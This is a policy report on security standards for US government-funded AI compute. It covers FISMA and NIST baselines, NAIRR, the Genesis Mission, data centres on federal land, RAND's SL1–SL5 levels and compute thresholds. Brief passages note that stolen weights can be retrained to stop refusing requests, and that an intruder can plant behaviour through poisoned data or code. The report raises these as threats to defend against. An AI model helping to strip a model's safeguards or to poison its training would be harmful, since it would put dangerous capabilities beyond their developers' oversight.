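# Safety, security and technical standards for government-funded AI compute in the United States

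## Government-funded AI compute and the rules that already apply

Government-funded AI compute is computing for artificial intelligence that the government buys, rents or subsidises, or that runs on public land. In the United States it takes three main forms. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, connects researchers to machines that universities, agencies and companies already run. The Department of Energy (DOE) is linking its national laboratories' supercomputers into one platform for AI-driven science. It also offers land at old nuclear sites to companies that want to build data centres. The three developed separately, and no single federal specification covers the security of all of them.

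### What a training cluster takes in and puts out

A training cluster is a set of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, built for AI calculations) connected by a fast network so that they can work on one model at once. A cluster may have a few dozen accelerators or many thousands. It also includes storage systems and a scheduler, the program that allocates machine time and sets the order in which users' jobs run.

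Training a model takes data, code and accelerator time. The model starts as a long list of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. The training code runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. One step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, L is the error on the batch, ∇L is the slope of that error for each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The cluster repeats this step until the error stops falling or the budget runs out.

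Chips fail during training runs that last for weeks, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other numbers the training code needs to resume. The final weights are the product of the run and are stored as an ordinary file. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it includes the extra numbers.

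Making that file can take months of work on expensive machines, but copying it takes hours at most. Whoever holds the copy can run the model on other hardware without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. This hardly matters for many academic models, because the researchers publish the weights anyway, but it matters a great deal for a model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. The federal government's testing centre for AI, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on such risks and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A checkpoint from late in a run is nearly as capable as the finished model and needs nearly the same protection.

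Theft is only one of the risks. An approved user can use allocated machine time to train a harmful model. An intruder who can alter the data or the code can plant behaviour in a model without its owners noticing. Some data, such as patient records, is sensitive even before training starts.

### The federal information security law

The general law on the security of federal computers is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 act of nearly the same name. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protection in proportion to the harm a breach could do. It covers systems that an agency uses or operates, and systems that a contractor or another organisation operates "on behalf of an agency". That phrase matters because public funding alone does not bring a system under the act.

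Congress left the technical content to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST's system has several layers.

Under FIPS 199, a *standard* (a binding rule), an agency rates each system separately for the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong person reads something), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (it is gone when needed). Limited harm is low impact, serious harm is moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm is high. A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings. On a training cluster, stolen weights are a loss of confidentiality, poisoned data is a loss of integrity, and a destroyed checkpoint is a loss of availability. If an official rates these moderate, low and low, the cluster is a moderate-impact system.

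A *control* is a single requirement, such as a second proof of identity at login or a log of who opened which file. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lists more than a thousand controls and control enhancements. A *baseline* is the set that NIST has picked from the catalogue for a given level of impact. The baselines contain roughly 150 items for low impact, 290 for moderate and 370 for high. An *overlay* is a documented adjustment of a baseline to one kind of system, such as supercomputers, which some controls that suit an office network would severely slow.

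When the controls are in place and an assessor has checked them, a senior official accepts the remaining risk by signing an authorisation to operate. Inspectors general evaluate each agency's security programme every year. Classified and other national security systems follow a parallel set of rules with its own governing committee.

These rules are thorough, but they were not written with AI in mind. FIPS 199 dates from 2004 and has no category for model weights, so the official who rates a cluster must work out alone what harm a stolen model could do. An official who thinks of weights as ordinary research data will rate them low, and the smallest baseline will then apply. Recent policy has not changed which systems the law covers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of national security, military and civilian federal systems, according to the White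 House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Those systems all belong to the government, unlike much of the computing described below.

### Shared research computing: the National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) brokers access to computing for academics and teachers whose institutions could not afford it. NSF started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals to run a permanent operations centre, the pilot includes 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners.

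The machines belong to what NSF calls resource providers, the private or federally funded organisations that operate the computing, data or models on offer. One provider is the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin, whose Frontera and Lonestar6 were among six national supercomputers in the pilot at its launch (TACC, 2024). Technology companies, including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, contribute in kind (Government Executive, 2026). Researchers apply for an allocation, and the agencies and companies behind the machines bear the cost.

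The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF has since made the arrangement permanent by funding an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads in collaboration with the Texas centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026), published on 1 September, reports that the award is $35 million over five years and that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The award averages $7 million a year and pays for coordination, a web portal, training and user support. Under its call for proposals, NSF will not fund the centre to buy or run the hardware that research projects depend on, or to hold the competitions that decide which resources to fund.

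The centre is to establish "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" while keeping to principles of openness, reciprocity and transparency. NSF did not define "appropriate", though it asked for leaders with cybersecurity experience and for access controls on the portal. The milestones for the first two years cover operations, communications, metrics, the portal and the handover from the pilot, but do not include a security plan. NSF can still add one, because it left the milestones open to revision and reserved the right to attach further conditions to the award. The centre's limited leverage is a harder problem, because it neither owns the machines nor selects the resources that NSF funds. Its main means of pressure is presumably to keep a substandard resource off the portal.

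FISMA fills only part of this gap. A DOE supercomputer lent to the programme is still a federal system, so federal rules apply. A university supercomputer that serves its users' own research generally falls outside the act, even if NSF paid for it, because the university is not running it on NSF's behalf. A company's cloud is subject to the company's terms, along with any federal authorisation it holds for other customers. Two researchers who apply through the same portal can therefore face quite different security rules.

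### The Genesis Mission and its platform

The Genesis Mission is DOE's programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Its central component, the American Science and Security Platform, is to combine laboratory supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The platform's stated purposes include large-scale model training and building foundation models (large general models that users adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences.

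DOE owns the laboratory supercomputers, and contractors run most of the laboratories. *Genesis Mission*, an Idaho National Laboratory slide deck (Myshatyn, 2026), puts the combined capacity of the department's machines at more than 4 zettaFLOPs (4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second), on about 230 megawatts of power. Private companies own the cloud infrastructure. The users are laboratory scientists and other participating agencies, and DOE intends to open parts of the platform to qualified researchers, innovators and companies, subject to vetting that the order requires. One part already in use, the American Science Cloud, links models, datasets and computing across the laboratories, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*.

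The order provided no money, and its main tasks are subject to available appropriations. The largest published figure is the more than $800 million in commitments that the Department of Energy (2026) announced in July 2026 from a consortium of its 17 laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 outside organisations. That total combines direct funding with computing credits, access to models and staff expertise, without a breakdown, so it cannot be used as a federal budget figure. The partners include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which train the most capable commercial models and are among the 24 signatories listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*.

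The order also told the Secretary of Energy to "seek to demonstrate" an initial working version of the platform within 270 days, a deadline that passed on 21 August 2026. The Department of Energy's page marking the mission's first year describes partnerships and capabilities but does not give a budget or the outcome of that demonstration.

The order's main security clause, section 3(b), requires the Secretary to operate the platform in line with its national security and competitiveness mission, including "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards and best practices". The word "applicable" limits the clause to rules that already exist, so it adds none. If a laboratory trains an unclassified biology model on the platform, for example, classification rules do not cover the model's weights, and supply-chain rules govern the equipment that the laboratory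 buys. That leaves FISMA and the baseline that follows from an official's rating, with the weakness described above.

The order's other security provisions are similar. Plans for bringing in outside datasets must include "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures", and contributing agencies are only "encouraged" to take security measures. The firmest provision requires the Secretary to set "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity for outside collaborators, including compliance with export controls, but it too leaves the standard to be written later. The order does not mention model weights. It requires a yearly report to the President on six subjects, including user numbers and scientific results, but does not require the report to cover security.

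Such general wording is reasonable only if someone then writes the detailed standards. An executive order should outlast current technology, and a general clause leaves specialists at the Department of Energy (DOE), which has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, free to set strict terms. But *The Genesis Mission Platform*, DOE's public description of the system, contains no detailed standards.

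NIST and DOE's Office of Science signed a memorandum of understanding in August 2026. NIST writes the government's security standards, but its announcement of the memorandum mentions none for the platform. NIST describes the memorandum as a research agreement on subjects such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST's contribution includes two centres that it runs with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. One develops AI agents for factories, starting with drone production, and the other builds agents to detect and repair cyberattacks on power grids, water plants and similar infrastructure.

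### Private data centres on federal land

The third arrangement is the largest in money and power, and the government acts mainly as landlord. In April 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) identified 16 of its sites as candidates. It then picked four where it would invite private developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A fifth project, at Portsmouth in Ohio, followed in March 2026.

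The Paducah project in Kentucky shows how the government and private companies divide responsibilities. The government still owns the site, a former uranium enrichment plant. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop and operate a $100 billion data centre there, and the utility NextEra is to build and own the power supply, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). Brookfield expects to spend about 30% of the money on construction and the rest on equipment such as servers and chips. In July 2026 it was still in talks with commercial partners about using the space. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* reports that the private partners are paying for the project. Some accounts give the completion date as 2031 and others as 2032.

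Plans at other sites are less advanced. At Savannah River, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre, but this is not a final award, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. At Oak Ridge, DOE is not taking up the proposals it requested, Pounds reported in August 2026 in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

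A company that leases federal land for a data centre and rents out computing to commercial customers is not operating a system on behalf of an agency, so FISMA would apply only if an agency became a customer. Otherwise, any security duty beyond those of an ordinary private data centre has to come from the lease. NNSA has made the Savannah River agreement subject to "safety and security evaluations", which could cover a lot or very little. Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 would have attached AI security terms to such leases, but it is no longer in force.

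The Paducah campus alone is planned to have over 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity, more than five times the power that all of DOE's supercomputers draw according to Myshatyn's figures. If the developers finish what they have announced, most of the AI computing with a federal connection will be at sites where federal security law applies least.

### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

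On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their communications, websites and policy documents. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal statute. The new term therefore covers even a simple prediction program, whereas researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. Earlier regulations, contracts and grants may keep the old wording, so readers looking up these programmes may find both terms.

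Several offices have also changed their names. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov reports that the office's programmes and solicitations continue as before. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its powers remain modest. NIST says the centre develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

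So far only the wording has changed. The September order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition and assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing one. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, laws and programmes that rely on the current one could cover fewer systems.

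## Setting the level of protection for each facility and project

Projects that run on government-funded AI compute vary widely. A graduate student may use a few accelerators for a week to train a small language model and then publish the weights with the paper, so a thief gains nothing by breaking in. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, costs far more to train. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. Foreign intelligence services have reason to want the weights of frontier models, and they have more time, money and skill than a criminal looking for an easy target.

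No single standard would work for both projects. A frontier run may need machines that have no internet connection and execute only reviewed code, but the student rewrites the code several times a day and could not work on such machines. Rules loose enough for the student would leave the frontier weights open to any competent attacker. An intermediate standard would burden the student and still not stop an intelligence service.

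An agency therefore has to set a required level of protection for each project and a maximum level for each facility. The required level depends on what someone could steal or damage and on who would try. The maximum level depends on the facility's buildings, machines and staff. No project should run at a facility whose maximum is below the project's requirement. When several projects share a cluster, the operator has to protect all of it to the level of the project with the highest requirement, or isolate that project from the rest.

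### Rating the harm

Federal agencies already rate their systems by harm, under the FIPS 199 method described earlier. An official writes the rating as

SC = {(confidentiality, x), (integrity, y), (availability, z)}

where x, y and z are the three impact ratings. Harm here means harm to the agency's operations, its assets or individuals. Minor financial loss is low, significant loss or injury short of a threat to life is moderate, and major loss or deaths are high.

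The student's model would rate low on all three. If a hospital researcher trained a model of the same size on patient records, it would rate at least moderate for confidentiality, because a breach would expose the patients and trained models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training data. The whole system takes the highest of the three ratings, so it would also be at least moderate. A model that can break into power companies' networks would rate high for confidentiality, because its theft could lead to deaths.

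The method has the advantage of covering every kind of loss and every kind of data, and federal law already requires it. Its weakness for AI is that the high rating groups together systems with different security needs. An air traffic control system and a cluster that holds the power-grid model would both rate high and start from the same 370 or so controls, even though the air traffic system mainly has to keep running and the cluster mainly has to keep a file from leaving. The rating also doesn't consider who might attack. Officials can adjust the baseline afterwards, but the rating does not require them to plan for a foreign intelligence service.

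The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's survey of widely used security standards, points out that these standards were not designed for AI training and do not adequately cover checkpoints. It recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and writing an overlay for training clusters. That is sensible for a frontier site, but the low baseline is still the right starting point for the student's cluster.

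### Rating the attacker

RAND's researchers based their five security levels, SL1 to SL5, on what different attackers can do. They interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from password guessing to armed break-ins, and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. A defence against a given method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Experts then revised the lists in several rounds. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

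| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training, a commercial cloud provider's physical security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
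| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, source-code audits of hardware, four independent layers |
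| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most of them. The leading cyber powers can routinely mount the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop, since each has the capacity for more than 100 a year.

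SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks at that level. This is a problem for shared research computing, where a university cluster may have hundreds of account holders and a changing group of student administrators. SL2 might be enough for models their developers will publish, but a cluster that holds anything worth stealing needs at least the insider measures of SL3.

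RAND's scale is narrower than the federal one because it covers only theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not poisoned training data, a destroyed checkpoint or leaked patient records. It also excludes openly released models. It assumes that the weights run to terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice than it would be for the 140-gigabyte model described earlier. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the approach to training techniques and know-how, with 44 methods of attack and five levels of its own. A limit on outgoing data would hardly protect some of these secrets, because a person can pass them on in a brief conversation.

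The federal and RAND scales overlap near the top. RAND lists compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the government's security programme for unclassified cloud services, as one of many items at SL4. At SL5 it calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret information in special compartments. A high federal rating therefore falls well short of protecting against a determined state. The two methods work best together, with the federal rating used to set the legal minimum and the RAND level used to specify the attacker to defend against.

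The levels are also not fully settled. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed on details of SL3. They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Turning SL5 into a standard

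If an agency put "SL5" in a contract, an auditor could not check compliance, because RAND described the level without writing testable requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to write them, drawing on AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is an overlay on NIST's control catalogue, so organisations that already use NIST's controls can see what SL5 would add.

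Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, they call for a network with no outside connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would run only tested and signed code, and nobody could program in them interactively. They aim to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to do so.

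The draft, version 0.1, deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and specialised hardware, and leaves most ordinary controls for later versions. Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker, and whether encryption can make long-distance links between sites safe enough.

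Federal work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 25 September, analyses threats to the computing environment and makes basic recommendations. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a parallel effort. NIST's (2026) agenda for its July workshop shows what else is coming, with talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for a data centre standard. The SL3 document may be the most useful for public programmes, most of which need more protection than a university cluster has, at far lower cost than a military vault.

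Estimates of existing facilities' security levels are informal. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not then possible. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few doing some of SL4 and others well behind. She stressed that the companies do not publish this information. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report which concluded that neither data centres nor AI companies could stop state hackers from taking weights. Companies may have improved since, but without a finished standard outsiders have no agreed way to check.

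RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) makes the most optimistic claim, that engineers could build an SL5 facility today with proven technology. This conflicts less with the 2024 verdict than it seems to, because the new design is for inference, which means running a finished model. An inference site can keep its software unchanged, restrict its connections and keep most people out. Training is harder to seal off because researchers keep changing the code and bringing in data. The claim also rests on a design rather than a working building, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

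*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start than to add it later. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) goes further, arguing that there is "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose site. If this is right, the Department of Energy needs to decide on a level of protection for a federal site like Paducah before the developer fixes the design. Once the halls are built, some of the higher levels may be impossible to reach at a reasonable price.

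### Training compute as a trigger

A programme also needs a rule for deciding which projects get a higher level. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, is the easiest trigger to apply because an operator can estimate it in advance:

C = N × R × u × t

N is the number of accelerators, R the operations each can perform per second, u the share of that speed the run achieves, and t the time in seconds. Take 10,000 accelerators at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of an NVIDIA H100 chip for 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform

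10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a model it has since replaced. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about four years to complete that training. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need around 145,000 of the same accelerators. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt any run that the 10,000-accelerator cluster could complete in nine months, which includes nearly all academic work.

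A compute threshold should specify numerical precision, because accelerators work much faster on less precise numbers and the same hardware would otherwise give very different results. The Idaho National Laboratory figure for all of DOE's machines together is 4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would match Grok 4's total training compute in under four days. Nobody could do this in practice, since the machines sit in different laboratories and a training run may not tolerate such low precision throughout. The threshold should also add up all the stages of training, or a user could stay below it by dividing one large run into several small ones.

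The more serious problem is that a capable model need not come from a large run. Developers publish the weights of some strong models, and anyone can fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on new data. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on a billion tokens therefore takes

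6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

This is less than a twenty-thousandth of the 30-day run above, and eight accelerators could do it in about a day and a half. If the original model already has a good deal of virology knowledge, a small run on specialist data could make it more useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen, yet the run would fall far below the compute threshold. Protecting the original weights would be pointless because they are already public, but the new weights and the specialist data are not public and could still be protected.

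If an agency also counted the compute that the original developer spent, the threshold would cover the virology project, but it would also cover a student who fine-tunes the same large model to summarise court opinions and poses no greater risk than before. No compute threshold can separate the two projects, because they differ in their data and purpose.

A training threshold may also cover a shrinking share of computing. Inference and continuing research appear to account for a growing share of spending, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A public cluster could host a stolen or dangerous model for months without training anything.

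### Capability, data and the definition in Executive Order 14141

A capability trigger raises the level of protection when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. This is closer to what an agency cares about, and it applies equally to a huge training run and a day of fine-tuning. Several AI companies already tie security measures to capability in their voluntary policies. The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) also gives the highest protection to models that pass a capability threshold, but it lets each organisation choose its own threshold. A public programme should probably not leave that choice to the project, which has an incentive to choose the cheaper level.

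The drawback is that testers need a model to test, so by the time they find a dangerous ability, the weights have already existed for days or weeks on the machine that trained them. RAND suggests applying stricter measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. An agency could set a provisional level based on the planned compute and the abilities of any model the project builds on, test checkpoints during the run, and then raise or lower the level based on the results. It would also need somewhere more secure to move a model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

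Sensitive data can justify a higher level of protection even for a tiny, harmless model. The hospital researcher's project would not reach any sensible threshold for compute or capability. Its level should be based on the patient records and remain in force until someone has checked whether the finished model can reproduce them. Each trigger covers cases that the others miss, so an agency would do best to apply all of them and use the highest level that results.

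The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14141, January 2025), which covered the use of federal land for AI, contained no compute figure. It instead defined a "frontier AI data center" as one that could develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model whose performance or training compute roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art when it is made. The order is no longer in force, but its definition remains a useful template for a facility-level trigger.

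A relative definition stays current as the field advances, whereas a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary projects as computing gets cheaper. But the relative definition is open to interpretation. The 10,000-accelerator cluster would need four years to match Grok 4, which is surely not a reasonable time frame, so it would fall outside the definition on compute. It might still qualify on performance if its users could fine-tune an open model that was already close to the best. A relative definition also lets facilities drop out as others grow, even though a model that could help someone attack a power grid does not become safer when a better one appears. An agency could therefore use the relative test to decide which new sites need strict design, and a fixed capability test to decide which models need strict protection.

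### What the top levels cost and who should pay

No source gives reliable cost estimates for each level. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. Much of the cost is lost productivity, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow people down. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

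Thiergart wants companies to be able to reach SL5 but openly acknowledges these difficulties. She considers the government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry and thinks the usual separation of secret work into small compartments would be prohibitively expensive. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She also leaves open whether a company could keep serving customers at all at SL5. The later draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would cap the rate at which data can leave an enclave and have staff carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. They accept that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

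Delay is expensive because the hardware loses value whether or not anyone uses it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster building, puts the capital cost of a data centre with H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. If security approval held up a finished site for six months, the loss would be about $56 million for a 10,000-chip cluster and over $800 million for the 145,000 chips that could train Grok 4 in 100 days. An agency can avoid much of this loss by completing the security review during construction, but only if it has already chosen a level of protection.

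The largest published cost estimate is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's security levels. Nevo wants the government to begin with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites for inference, and then build full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. For comparison, Brookfield expects construction at Paducah to cost about $30 billion, excluding equipment.

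The economic case for public money is that companies do not bear all the harm from a theft. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it against American hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. He points out that Google DeepMind's plan at the time called for only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Some capabilities, such as deep background checks and secret intelligence about attackers, are also largely limited to governments.

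Nevo also argues that secure buildings and chips take years to develop, so a government that waits until it needs SL5 will not have it. He recommends paying for the option now and deciding later whether to use it, which he argues does not in itself slow AI development. His argument is persuasive for research, feasibility studies and pilots, which are cheap compared with what they could save. It is much weaker for full-scale sites, where construction is most of the expense and a government that has spent tens of billions of dollars on a site will be under pressure to use it.

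Caution about the larger sums is warranted for good reasons. The main beneficiaries would include some of the world's richest companies, which might spend less of their own money on security if they expected the government to pay. Some experts doubt that anything stops a top-priority state operation, and if they are right, the money could be wasted. IAPS notes that foreign states often breach high-security government systems as well. Stolen weights will also lose much of their value if rivals soon publish or build equally capable models. Thiergart replies to this last point that close competition makes sabotage more tempting, since a rival could ruin a training run at a critical moment. That is a fair argument for protecting integrity and availability, but not for RAND's measures as they stand, which deal with theft.

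The opportunity cost is also large, since $20 billion could fund the NAIRR operations centre's $35 million award more than 500 times. A programme meant to widen access to computing could lose most of its purpose if one secure building used up its budget.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives some guidance on where to begin. It reports a survey in which more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked proposals. Public-private partnerships for joint investment came sixth for importance. The six most cost-effective proposals were much cheaper, and included a shared library of security tools, specifications for expert attack tests and plans for responding to incidents. The results deserve somewhat less weight because several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues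 disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Sella Nevo is also a senior author, so the survey is not fully independent of the other arguments for public spending.

The government could also offer incentives other than cash. IFP proposes that companies receive faster permits and help with financing power plants in return for committing to stronger security. Thiergart similarly suggests tying cheap power to a security level. This approach suits sites on federal land, where the government can offer these benefits and the companies can afford the security. It would not help a university cluster, whose owner has no power plant to build and would need a grant to go beyond basic security.

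## Securing the computing environment

Suppose a hospital researcher wants to fine-tune an open model with 70 billion parameters on patient records, using a university cluster shared by hundreds of other people. The records make the job at least moderate-impact, but the administrators can't determine from that rating who else may use her machines or where her checkpoints should go. Those decisions depend on which part of the cluster the job has reached.

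NIST divides a cluster into four zones. The access zone connects to the outside network and includes the login machines, web portals and data-transfer machines. The management zone runs the scheduler and the administrators' tools. The computing zone contains the accelerators, and the data storage zone holds datasets, checkpoints and results. A node is a single server in any zone.

### The three NIST documents

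The zones come from NIST's work on supercomputers. *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes each zone and the threats to it. The document is a conceptual guide, not a checklist, so an auditor could not use it to pass or fail a cluster.

SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, adds the controls. The draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) takes the 287 controls of the moderate baseline, adds one that limits how many sessions an account may have open at once, and adjusts 60 of them for supercomputers. NIST released the final version on 4 May 2026 (NIST, 2026), keeping the moderate baseline and the total of 60 adjusted controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). An agency should take the exact wording from the final version, since details may have changed.

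A national laboratory can use the overlay now, but an agency with a high-impact cluster would itself have to apply the overlay's adjustments to the larger baseline. According to the draft, a system with multiple tenants (separate users or organisations that share the machines) may also need its own overlay. Most shared research clusters have multiple tenants in this sense.

SP 800-239, the July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, compares AI data centres with supercomputers. The access zone does much more in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer. It may run a gateway that passes outside requests to finished models, and it brings in data from external sources, sometimes in real time. The management zone has more to monitor, and the computing zone is so dense that hardware fails daily or even hourly. The draft contains no controls, and Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines.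 The comment period has closed.

Private companies do not have to follow the draft for now. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects that the finished guidance may be incorporated into federal contracts, as SP 800-53 was. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends an overlay for training clusters. This would extend the approach of NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to the infrastructure on which AI systems run.

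### How the overlay adjusts one control

For example, control AC-2 (account management) in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to decide which kinds of account exist, who may hold them, who approves them and when to close them. The control applies to the system as a whole, and the draft overlay adjusts it by setting a different rule for each zone.

| Zone | Who may log in, under the draft overlay | What the rule prevents |
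|---|---|---|
| Access | All authorised users and administrators | Entry by strangers |
| Management | Administrators only | A user changing the scheduler or the cluster's settings |
| Computing | Administrators, and users on the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them | A user entering a node where someone else's job is running |
| Data storage | Administrators only; users reach their files through a file service | A user taking control of the storage servers |

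If the scheduler assigns the hospital researcher eight nodes, she can access only those eight. An attacker who steals her password is limited to the same nodes but can still open every file she can, because the file service applies the same permissions to both. AC-2 therefore needs to be combined with file permissions and with another rule in the draft, under which rights in one zone do not automatically carry over to the next.

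The overlay also leaves some decisions to the operator. It does not adjust the related control on disabling old accounts, so the university must decide how soon a departing student loses access.

### Login and data transfer

Under the draft overlay, a researcher needs multi-factor authentication to enter the cluster, but can then move between nodes without repeating it as long as she keeps the same identity. A laboratory that issues federal smart cards may accept a different second factor from outside users, who usually have no such card.

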